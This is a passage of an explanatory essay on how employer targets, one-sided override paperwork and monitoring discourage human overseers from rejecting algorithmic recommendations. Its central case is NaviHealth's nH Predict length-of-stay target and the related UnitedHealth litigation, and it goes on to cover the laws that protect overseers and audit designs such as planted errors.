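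In the UK, a Home Office tool that recommends action in immigration cases reportedly requires officials to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. The Allegheny hotline has a similar rule for its highest scores. If each explanation took ten minutes, an official who rejected six of 30 recommendations in a day would spend an hour writing explanations. An official with a daily quota therefore has a reason to accept doubtful recommendations even if no manager looks at the override rate.

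Forms that require officials to give reasons only when they override a recommendation also limit what an auditor can find out later. The file contains a reason for every override, which a manager can criticise, but none for acceptances. If officials are rubber-stamping recommendations, the auditor would have no written reasons to examine in those cases.

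## Employers that set targets for following or using AI

The Allegheny hotline staff suspected that their agency limited overrides, but nobody told them what the limit was. NaviHealth, a US company that manages nursing-home stays for health insurers, put its limit in writing. In 2023 it expected case managers to keep the total length of their patients' stays within 1% of an algorithm's prediction.

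Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, revealed the target that November. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their four 2023 articles about NaviHealth and its owner, UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. The reporters used internal documents and messages, court records, and interviews with former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously.

### How a prediction became a target

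NaviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide older Americans' public health coverage. Many patients are too weak to go home when they leave hospital, so they spend some weeks in a nursing home for rehabilitation. These stays are expensive, and some last longer than they need to. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of 6 million earlier patients.

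STAT describes a case manager running the software for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The case manager answered questions such as how much trouble the man had eating with a spoon, and within minutes the software predicted a stay of 17 days. The case manager immediately doubted the estimate.

Several former employees thought the tool was useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but objected to how managers used it after UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in May 2020. They said the predicted date had been a guide before the purchase but then became a date the company tried to hit.

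The internal documents support that account. In 2022 NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days. For 2023 it lowered this to less than 1%. The company applied the target to the combined days of all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten people, they could stay for about 101 days in total.

This is an unusual agreement target. It doesn't count individual overrides, so a case manager could keep one patient for an extra week if others left early. It also discourages only totals above the prediction, since a total below it meets the target.

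Suppose a case manager has 27 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days. Their predicted stays total 459 days, so a 1% target allows about four and a half extra days, or roughly four hours per patient, compared with 12 hours under the 3% target. A group representing nursing homes told the Senate about a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but who had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. Keeping that one patient until the treatment ended would use more than three times the allowance for all 27 patients.

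The case manager can also miss the target by chance. If the algorithm is right on average, its predictions are typically off by eight days in either direction, and she handles 48 patients a month, she would exceed the 1% limit through chance alone in about 44% of months and the 3% limit in about 33%. A supervisor who treats every miss as poor performance will therefore often be wrong.

The 2023 document also said that the total included "short stays", when a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document didn't mention them. If NaviHealth left them out in 2022, the two targets are not directly comparable, because short stays lower the total and make any limit easier to meet. Including them also means that a bad outcome can improve a case manager's score. If a patient predicted to stay 17 days is rushed back to hospital on day three, the case manager's other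 patients can use the remaining 14 days.

### Two layers of human review

NaviHealth had people checking the algorithm at two levels. Case managers, who are mostly nurses and therapists, collected the medical records, ran nH Predict and spoke to patients and nursing homes. They then decided whether to press for more care or recommend that payment stop. A physician, whom the company calls a medical director, made the final decision to stop payment.

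UnitedHealth Group relies heavily on this division of labour in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that case managers can approve care but cannot deny it, and that only physicians deny care, which they do "without relying on nH Predict". On this account, the case managers, who had the length-of-stay target, had no power to refuse anyone.

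But case managers still influence which cases reach the physicians. According to the filing, a case manager who reviews a patient's stay either authorises more time or refers the case to a physician. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients near their predicted dates, if case managers refer 50 and physicians deny 60% of referrals, 30 patients lose their payment. If the target leads case managers to refer 70 and physicians deny the same share, 42 patients lose it. The target would then cause 12 more denials even if the physicians never changed their standards or looked at the algorithm.

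The second layer would prevent this if the physicians read the files carefully enough to notice that the extra 20 patients had stronger cases. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care. A supervisor answered that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document. According to the court filing, the company currently has about 2,000 case managers and 122 physicians, or roughly 16 case managers per physician.

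One older case also casts some doubt on UnitedHealth's description. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. A NaviHealth physician cited that figure in asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer issued the denial two days later. According to her notes, she couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom without help, and a federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The physician might have reached the same conclusion without the estimate. UnitedHealth did not yet own NaviHealth, and Walter's insurer was a different company.

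Sometimes NaviHealth removed front-line staff's discretion. Until November 2023, its rules stopped them from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived in a nursing home and required them to send those requests to a physician. A current and a former employee said that the physicians nearly always refused. NaviHealth disputed this, but said that it did not know its denial rates. It said it had sent these cases to physicians because they were complex, and that it dropped the rules after an internal review found that front-line staff could handle more of them. The employee who had worked under the rules said NaviHealth had "tied our hands so tight" and was astonished by the change.

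### Conversations on the record

NaviHealth recorded more than the length-of-stay figure. In a training document, it told case managers to discuss the algorithm's predictions with patients and nursing-home staff on the first visit and again a day or two before a denial. Case managers had to log every conversation, and managers audited the logs. A staff presentation also showed how many patients each case manager handled per day and what share of conversations took place in person.

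Auditing a conversation could improve oversight, for example by checking whether the case manager had asked about pain or stairs. But NaviHealth's training material suggests that the company had a preferred answer. If a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave, case managers were to reply that the prediction was based on similar patients across the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to elicit evidence for a longer stay. That is possible, since a good nurse could answer the question. But people who know what their auditors want to hear tend to say it, as research on process accountability would predict.

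Case managers also had little time. The one who doubted the 17-day estimate had 27 patients, and had 40 in one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 1 to 1.5 hours per patient, including calls, meetings and paperwork. "No one can be that fast and that effective", the case manager said. This workload left too little time to gather evidence against a prediction that the case manager already had a reason to accept.

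### What the documents show, and what former staff say

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, is the only former case manager who let STAT use her name. She recalled a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who couldn't yet climb the stairs in his home when his predicted discharge date arrived. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom. The head of rehabilitation refused to consider it. Lynch also thought Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay, so it's unclear whether the algorithm was wrong about what the insurer had to pay for.

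NaviHealth put Lynch on a performance plan and gave her chances to improve before dismissing her in spring 2023. She said she was dismissed for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account supports the claim that the target had consequences, but it can't show that missing the target alone would have got her fired.

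The evidence for the different parts of the story varies a lot in strength.

| Claim | Evidence | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| NaviHealth set a target of 3%, then less than 1% | Performance-goal documents and, for the 1% target, a staff presentation | It was one of several measures, based on company-wide data |
| Missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal | Former case managers | Supervisors looked into the reasons and did not judge anyone on it in isolation |
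| Physicians overruled staff who wanted longer stays for patients on intravenous drugs | Internal messages from 2021 | It was unaware of these complaints |
| Supervisors told staff to reopen a case as soon as a patient won an appeal | One former case manager | A new denial may follow if an obstacle to discharge has gone, or if the company disagrees with the appeal decision |
| Supervisors criticised individuals whose patients appealed often | Lynch | It asks about appeals in order to improve its service |

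UnitedHealth denied that NaviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". A NaviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted stays "are estimates only". Both statements can accurately describe the tool without addressing the complaint about the target. An estimate with no formal authority can still affect an employee's decisions if their performance review depends on staying close to it.

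The reply that the target was one measure among several is more relevant, because a case manager who scored well on the others might have felt free to miss it. The staff presentation also shows that the target did not fully determine how long patients stayed. The case managers in the presentation met the target early in 2023, but by the summer their patients' stays were longer than it allowed. They may have pushed for longer stays when they thought patients needed them. Appeals are another likely cause, since a supervisor's figures showed that they had added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first several months of the year.

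Appeals could have given NaviHealth a rough measure of accuracy. An outside reviewer's decision in a patient's favor is evidence, though not proof, that the company stopped payment too early. Case managers said supervisors treated appeals mainly as extra days and wanted to know why patients had filed them. A company interested in accuracy would also have tracked which denials reviewers kept reversing and which case managers had predicted those reversals.

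### The lawsuit

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, the same day STAT revealed the target. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, as summarised by Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing.

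A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two claims about the insurance contract to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs say an algorithm made them instead.

That question is narrower than whether the target distorted anyone's judgement. A court could find that physicians made every denial, as UnitedHealth says, and rule in its favour even if case managers recommended some of those denials to protect their scores.

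The two sides have nevertheless argued about this link. The plaintiffs asked for records of how NaviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its employees. UnitedHealth offered the criteria it used to assess physicians, and documents showing that their pay did not depend on how many requests they denied. It argued that case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because case managers don't deny requests.

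The magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, disagreed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, called the records about case managers "directly relevant". UnitedHealth must produce those records back to November 2017, along with the equivalent records for physicians who make recommendations about this kind of care. It must also produce what its internal AI Review Board wrote about nH Predict. Elkins refused a broader request for every NaviHealth employee's disciplinary file and did not require the company to hand over nH Predict's source code and data.

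The order covers records from 2017 onwards, which could be valuable to anyone studying the target. They include years before UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth, as well as the years of the 3% and 1% targets. If case managers asked for fewer extensions for similarly ill patients after each change, that would be much better evidence of the target's effect than anyone has published so far.

UnitedHealth Group's most recent answer to the complaint, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), says that Frank Perry, another patient in the case, received notice on May 10, 2023 that his coverage would end. An appeal overturned that decision on May 13, and a second notice followed on May 15. This fits the former case manager's account of new denials arriving days after a successful appeal. However, Perry lost both appeals against the second notice, so an outside reviewer apparently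 agreed with the company that time.

None of this has been tested at trial. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (May 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and said the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Both dates may slip, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for September 1 records that she gave the plaintiffs' experts an extra month and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. NaviHealth has been called Home & Community Care since 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

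### Did denials rise because of the target?

A Senate subcommittee investigated UnitedHealth and two other insurers and published *Refusal of Recovery* in October 2024. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, later wrote in *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* (2025) that it had reviewed more than 280,000 pages of company documents. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, and that its rate for nursing homes rose ninefold.

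These figures, which people often mention alongside the 1% target, count requests for permission to start care, whereas the target concerned how long patients stayed. They also end in 2022, before the target existed. UnitedHealth started using NaviHealth's services in July 2019, so the rise coincides with the company's arrival, but the totals can't separate the effects of its staff, its rules for front-line reviewers and its software.

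NaviHealth did use the algorithm at the earlier stage for a while, according to one current and one former employee. UnitedHealth says in a court filing that case managers have not used it for any part of those reviews since May 2023, which implies that they did before then. The company also says that physicians never relied on it to deny such requests.

### Denials by the batch

A lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, alleges a different failure of human review. According to Potter, the complaint says that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. The plaintiffs filed the suit in federal court in California in July 2023, according to Albarazi (2026), *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026*. Cigna is fighting the case.

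If the allegation is right, the doctors could not have been reading the claims. At one claim per second, a doctor would deny 900 in the 15 minutes that the hypothetical claims reviewer needs to fetch one hospital file. The doctor would have no doubts to suppress, because a second is too short to form any. A NaviHealth case manager, by contrast, might spend an hour on a patient, conclude that the prediction was wrong, and then worry about how an extension would affect her figures.

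The remedies differ too. More time per claim would give Cigna's doctors a chance to find mistakes. More time would also help a NaviHealth case manager argue better for an extension, but the days the extension added would still count against her.

However, a company can build a tool that approves denials in bulk without scoring anyone on how many they sign, so a fast rate doesn't show that there was a speed target. The allegation about PxDx is therefore better evidence of how little checking a signature can involve than of how doctors respond when an employer times them. The pressure that Kaiser's advice-line nurses described is a closer example of how clinicians respond to being timed.

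### Targets for using AI

Technology companies have been measuring how much their staff use AI. By 2026 Meta had a leaderboard based on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At Amazon, some staff reportedly ran needless AI tasks even though the company had told them that usage would not count in their performance reviews.

An employee can use AI often without deferring to it. Suppose one engineer asks an AI system for code 200 times in a week and rejects 150 of the results, while a colleague asks 20 times and accepts everything unread. The first engineer will rank far higher on the leaderboard, even though the colleague is the one rubber-stamping the AI's code.

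A token count may even reward rejection, because an engineer who sends bad code back for another attempt uses more tokens than one who accepts the first version. Counting the share of the company's finished code that AI wrote has the opposite effect. Rejecting the AI's code and writing a replacement by hand lowers that share, so the measure is in effect a target for accepting the AI's work. Managers might describe both measures as tracking "AI adoption".

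The needless tasks at Amazon look like gaming. They waste computing power and distort the company's figures, but they don't let bad code through if nobody uses the results. They also suggest that promising not to use a number in reviews may not stop employees from gaming it. Employees may doubt that the promise will last, or think that their manager will be influenced by the figures anyway.

Usage pressure could still weaken checking indirectly, by increasing the amount of work to check. An engineer with ten hours a week to review 20 code changes can spend half an hour on each. If AI tools triple the number of changes and nobody adds reviewing time, each gets ten minutes. More faults will probably get through, even if the engineer trusts the AI no more than before and has no new reason to please a manager. A rise in software faults after a company introduces a usage target is therefore hard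 to interpret, because the cause could be shorter reviews, greater deference, or just more code.

A company could separate these explanations with a fairly simple trial. It would introduce the leaderboard for a random half of its teams and add some changes with known faults to every team's review queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching customers. If the leaderboard teams caught fewer faults, the company could compare reviews that took equally long. A remaining gap would suggest that engineers had become more willing to accept the AI's code. This comparison would not distinguish engineers who noticed a fault and let it pass from those who missed it, but asking reviewers how confident they were in each change would help.

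### People who rate AI output

AI laboratories also pay people, often through contractors, to rate their models' output. Raters might compare two answers to a question or mark one for accuracy, and laboratories use the ratings to train and test models. Raters are overseers only in a loose sense, because they usually don't accept or reject a recommendation about a claim or a patient. But a contractor can monitor them by limiting the time for each task, tracking their activity and scoring their agreement.

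The contractor may compare a rater's judgement with those of other raters, whereas the insurance supervisor uses the dashboard to compare a decision with the software's. Scoring agreement between raters can catch people who click at random, but it can also penalise the most careful rater. Suppose an answer contains a subtle error that each of two other raters has a 30% chance of noticing. A rater who finds it will disagree with both of them about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). If her pay depends on matching the others, she does better by predicting their ratings, much like the managers in the herding models. If the contractor's "correct" rating comes from another AI model, the score becomes a target for agreeing with AI.

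Time limits add to the problem. If an answer makes six factual claims and each takes two minutes to check, a rater with five minutes can check only two and has to judge the rest by how plausible they sound. Other raters under the same limit have to do the same, so their ratings may agree closely and still be wrong. A better test would include some answers with known errors and score raters on whether they found them, even when the majority did not.

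### What selected and adversarial cases can prove

Journalists look for wrongdoing and plaintiffs' lawyers choose sympathetic clients, but this selection matters little for some claims. One authentic document is enough to establish that NaviHealth set a 1% target, however STAT found it. A handful of former employees, including one who supported the algorithm's use, is enough to show that some people felt pressure to follow it, unless they are all mistaken or lying.

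STAT interviewed five former employees for one article and three for another. The company now has about 2,000 case managers. People who left unhappy or lost their jobs have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who thought the target was reasonable, so these interviews are weak evidence of how common such experiences were.

The lawsuit's most quoted number, a "90% error rate" for nH Predict, can mislead badly because of selection. As Potter explains, the complaint bases it on the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. But some of the sickest patients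 are too ill to appeal, so many wrong denials may have gone unchallenged.

Both extremes are implausible. Having independent doctors review the files for a random sample of a few hundred unappealed denials would greatly narrow the range. The doctors would also need to see what the case manager had recommended. A wrong denial that she had argued against points to a problem with the physician or the company's rules, while one she had recommended might come from the target, the caseload or an honest mistake.

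Lawsuits have one advantage over interviews and surveys because a judge can force an employer to hand over records it would never give a researcher. The NaviHealth records could be used to test directly whether the target changed case managers' recommendations. Near the end of each scoring period, some case managers will have been just over the 1% limit and others well under it. If those over the limit asked for fewer extensions than colleagues under it with similar patients, and asked for more again once the next period began, the target was probably affecting their recommendations. The parties may settle before anyone makes that comparison, and the records could then stay private.

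## Laws and workplace rules that protect an overseer who disagrees

NaviHealth's case managers could recommend a longer stay than the algorithm predicted, but the extra days counted against them. Many laws on human oversight leave overseers in a similar position by letting them reject a recommendation without protecting them from their employers if they do.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties on companies and public bodies rather than on individual overseers. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

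"Support" could plausibly include the 15 minutes the claims reviewer needs to fetch a hospital file, but the Act sets no minimum time and lets organisations arrange their own resources. It also has no specific rule against disciplining someone for an override. EU whistleblowing law protects a worker who reports a breach of the Act, but a reviewer who rejects a bad recommendation isn't reporting a breach. Her lawyer might argue that someone punished for overriding doesn't really have "authority". No court has considered that argument, because these duties do not apply yet.

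These EU AI Act rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days before that date (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The amendments delayed the rules until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and migration (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, the new start date is August 2, 2028 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*).

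Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers. If an insurer used AI to score its reviewers, the scoring system would need its own overseer. A dashboard that only counts overrides probably isn't AI under the Act. The reviewer's claims software may also fall outside Annex III, since the entry on life and health insurance lists risk assessment and pricing but not claims.

### The Platform Work Directive

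A second EU law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, protects overseers directly. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which use software to assign work, set pay and suspend accounts. Article 10 requires them to employ enough people to oversee these decisions and to give those people the authority to override them. The overseers must also have "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing their job.

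Suppose the software at a food-delivery company recommends suspending a courier for fraud, and an employee rejects the recommendation because the courier's phone had lost its signal. If her manager cut her bonus for overriding the software too often, that could count as adverse treatment, but she might have trouble proving why she lost the bonus. The company could also argue that it was penalising careless decisions, and the directive doesn't clearly distinguish protected disagreement from poor work.

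The protection covers only oversight of decisions about people who work through platforms. About 43 million people in the EU do so (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), but the overseers must be a far smaller group, and the claims reviewer isn't among them.

Most of these overseers can't rely on the directive yet either. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law, and Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, that only four of the 27 had done so. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, points to Lithuania as the fourth. About half of the other countries were debating bills. Germany was further behind, as its upper house, the Bundesrat, was still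 calling on the government in November to present a draft (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

A worker generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until her country has passed a law to implement it. Until Germany does so, an overseer at a German delivery company has only the protection of existing German law.

### California's laws on discipline and clinical judgement

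US states have mostly protected the people software makes decisions about. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated how employers use AI to hire, promote, discipline and dismiss people. According to HR Dive, he objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools, and that its restrictions were too broad.

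The bill's sponsor, Jerry McNerney, later introduced a narrower version, SB 947. It replaced the advance notice that Newsom had objected to with notice afterwards, according to The Contrarian. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it applies from July 1, 2027.

*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) prohibits an employer from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output or other information, such as the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If that person finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer cannot use that output. Each violation carries a $500 penalty.

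In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), a Kaiser Permanente worker says her hoarse voice makes her struggle with software that scores her empathy. Under the new law, an employer that wanted to fire someone mainly because of such a score would need a person to check it, perhaps by listening to the calls.

This reviewer is unusual among overseers because her objection has legal force. But the law bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under it, complain, or help to enforce it, and doesn't mention reviewers. She could argue that rejecting a misleading score helps to enforce the law. Her employer could answer that she was only doing her job, and that it may count how often she refuses to corroborate scores.

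SB 947 would also do little for an overseer disciplined over her override rate. Its definition of an automated decision system leaves out calculators and databases, so it may not cover a simple count. Even if it does, a manager could corroborate the figure by counting the overrides again, which wouldn't show whether any of them were wrong.

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed clinician "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979*. He vetoed AB 2575, which would have added protection for health workers after they exercised that judgment. The June 18 version, printed in LegiScan's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on,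 the output". Legislators amended the bill again before passing it.

Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). This is a real difficulty, because someone has to judge the treatment to decide whether a hospital punished a nurse for disagreeing with the software or for treating a patient badly.

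The *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposes AB 2575, says the bill would prevent a hospital from acting against a worker even when a patient is harmed. That seems to overstate the June version, which kept the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, had worried that an earlier version would shield staff from accountability, and the later wording added "solely".

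The word "solely" would have made the bill easier for employers to accept but also easier to avoid, because they would have needed only one other reason. Overseers who check recommendations take longer than those who don't, so many of the people who override most will also look slow, and an employer could cite that instead.

AB 2575 would also have stopped a company that made or deployed a clinical AI system from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system freed the company from liability. The clinician could still have shared the blame. Newsom's veto message didn't discuss this provision.

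| Law | Power to reject the output | Protection from punishment for doing so | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No specific rule | Applies to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | Four countries met the deadline |
| California SB 947 | Yes, and the employer then cannot use the output | Doesn't name the reviewer | Applies from July 1, 2027 |
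| California AB 1979 | Yes, for licensed clinicians | No specific rule | Signed |
| California AB 2575 | Yes, for workers giving direct care | Yes | Vetoed |

Health insurance laws come closest to covering the claims reviewer's work. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from denying medically necessary care based solely on an algorithm and has required a licensed clinician to supervise such decisions, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* reports that Washington and Utah have similar rules. These laws determine who signs the denial, but they don't stop the insurer from scoring that person on how often she agrees with the software.

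Liability could indirectly protect overseers who disagree with an automated tool. Since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to cite such a tool as a defense against a discrimination complaint, according to The Contrarian. An employer that must answer for the tool's mistakes has more reason to want its overseers to catch them.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, some about the Allegheny hotline's tool. The weakest restrict only fully automated decisions. Others stress that a person may override the software, and the most demanding require human involvement to be "meaningful".

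Green's first claim is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. His second is that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe without making them safer, since an agency can adopt one as long as somebody reviews its output, and the review catches little. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the employee who approved the decision.

He proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He does not conclude that governments should let the software decide alone.

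The best reply to Green is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which organisations can change. Gaube and colleagues treat overseers' time, training, tools and authority as parts of a design, and judge the design by whether it reduces harm, though they don't address Green's argument point by point. They see human oversight as one layer of protection among several. They also accept much of Green's worry, warning that a poor design can make people responsible for harm they are unable to prevent.

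Evidence from real workplaces partly supports both views. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode, which supports Green's view. But the hotline staff noticed many of the scores that a software fault had corrupted, so it is too sweeping to say that people can't oversee algorithms. Green seems right about laws that accept any human signature, while Gaube and colleagues better explain why overseers' performance varies so much.

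Both positions call for testing the overseers along with the software. They differ more over what happens if the test goes badly. An agency that follows Green would have to give up the algorithm, whereas a rule that only requires oversight lets the agency promise better training and keep using it.

A test before launch could also miss the effect of surveillance. Reviewers might catch 80% of errors in a trial where nobody counts their overrides, but fewer once a supervisor can see the count on a dashboard. To detect this effect, an agency would have to run the test under the targets and monitoring it intends to use, and repeat it when they change.

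### Equal paperwork for agreeing and disagreeing

Employers can change what they measure without waiting for a law. The easiest change is probably to revise the form overseers fill out so that agreeing with the AI takes as much writing as overriding it.

In the incentive model, an override burden of 4 raised the reviewer's threshold from 50% to 70%. If accepting a recommendation also carries a burden of 4, the threshold returns to 50%, because only the difference between the two burdens matters.

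Two experiments partly support this idea. Writing reasons helped students reject flawed suggestions, and extra work discouraged annotators from correcting an AI. Neither experiment compared a two-sided form with the one-sided form that the Allegheny hotline uses, so they don't show the effect of making the burdens equal.

Requiring the same paperwork for agreeing with the software and overriding it also takes a lot of time. A reviewer who handles 40 claims a day and spends three minutes explaining each would spend two hours writing. The insurer could instead have the software pick one claim in ten at random, after she has decided, and require a fuller explanation whether she agreed or not. At ten minutes each, four explanations would take 40 minutes, and she couldn't avoid them by agreeing. The company would lose her reasons for most overrides, though a short tick-box list could record some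 of them.

### Scoring accuracy and reviewing overrides

Of these designs, replacing an agreement target with a measure of accuracy has the best experimental support. Holding people accountable for accuracy reduced automation bias among students, but not clearly among airline pilots. Tennis umpires whose calls were subject to review mainly changed which mistakes they made. The Upwork experiment suggests that an employer should also remove the agreement figure, because workers did worse when their reliance on the AI was visible along with their accuracy.

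Small samples make individual scores unreliable. Suppose an auditor checks 20 of a reviewer's claims each month and she makes the right decision 90% of the time. By luck, she will get a perfect score about one month in eight and 80% or less about as often. A company that ranks people every month on these scores would often reward or punish them for luck. Pooling a year of audits would help, as would counting wrong refusals more heavily than wrong payments if wrong refusals do more harm.

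Independent review of overrides lets someone other than the supervisor decide whether the reviewer was right to reject the software's recommendation. But auditing only overrides pushes her towards accepting its recommendations, as in the incentive model. A fairer audit would also include claims where she accepted the recommendation, and would hide from the auditor what the software had recommended.

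There is a theoretical reason to expect that protecting overseers who disagree with an AI would reduce deference, but none of the studies of overseers covered here tested this directly. The Allegheny records don't settle the question, because staff left most excessive scores uncorrected even where an override needed no approval.

Another problem with random audits is that, when the software is good, they find too few errors to show whether a reviewer is checking. If two in 100 accepted recommendations are wrong, an auditor who reads 50 of them will find one error on average.

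### Planted errors

An employer can get around this shortage by adding errors of its own. The best-known example is in airport security, where software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. The employer learns how many threats each screener catches, and screeners see many more threats than they otherwise would.

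The extra practice may matter as much as the measurement, since people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in 100 did.

Suppose the claims software makes one serious error in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who reads 40 claims a day will meet one about every 25 working days. If the company planted one error a day, she would meet errors 26 times as often, and after a month the company could estimate how many she catches.

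This evidence concerns visual search, not insurance files. It is good reason to expect that planted errors keep overseers alert, but it doesn't show that they make an overseer willing to reject a recommendation her manager wants her to accept. A reviewer who notices a planted error but approves it to protect her override rate fails the test just like one who missed it. If failing has consequences, the test at least gives her a reason to object.

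A reviewer who sees a planted error every day may decide that the software is worse than it is and start rejecting correct recommendations, so the company should also include cases where it knows the recommendation is right. If the planted errors look artificial, reviewers may learn to recognize the tests without getting better at catching real mistakes. The system also has to stop any planted refusal from reaching a real claimant.

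### Are tests and audits just more surveillance?

A reviewer might reasonably object that her employer has replaced a count of overrides with secret traps. Planted errors and audits are surveillance, because they record her decisions and can produce a score that someone later uses to fire her. Truck drivers felt insulted by devices that implied nobody trusted them, and in one experiment employees who believed they were being electronically monitored cheated more. A test meant to make overseers careful could have the same effects.

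The main argument for these methods is that they measure the job itself. Twenty test claims a month can show whether an overseer would catch a mistake, which a tracker that records her keystrokes or breaks can't do, even though it collects much more data about her. Employers could also tell staff that tests exist, agree the rules with their representatives, and delete individual results after a fixed period.

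That answers the complaint about how much data the employer collects better than it answers the complaint about what the employer may do with the results. If an insurer plants errors to test a reviewer but keeps the old dashboard, the reviewer is under more surveillance and has two scores that reward different behaviour.

### What airlines do with flight data

Airlines have long collected detailed flight data without using most of it to punish people. An airliner records its speed, height, position and control settings throughout a flight. After landing, software searches the recording for events such as an approach that was too fast or too high. The United States calls these programmes Flight Operational Quality Assurance and makes them voluntary. The EU requires them for larger airliners and stipulates that they must be "non-punitive".

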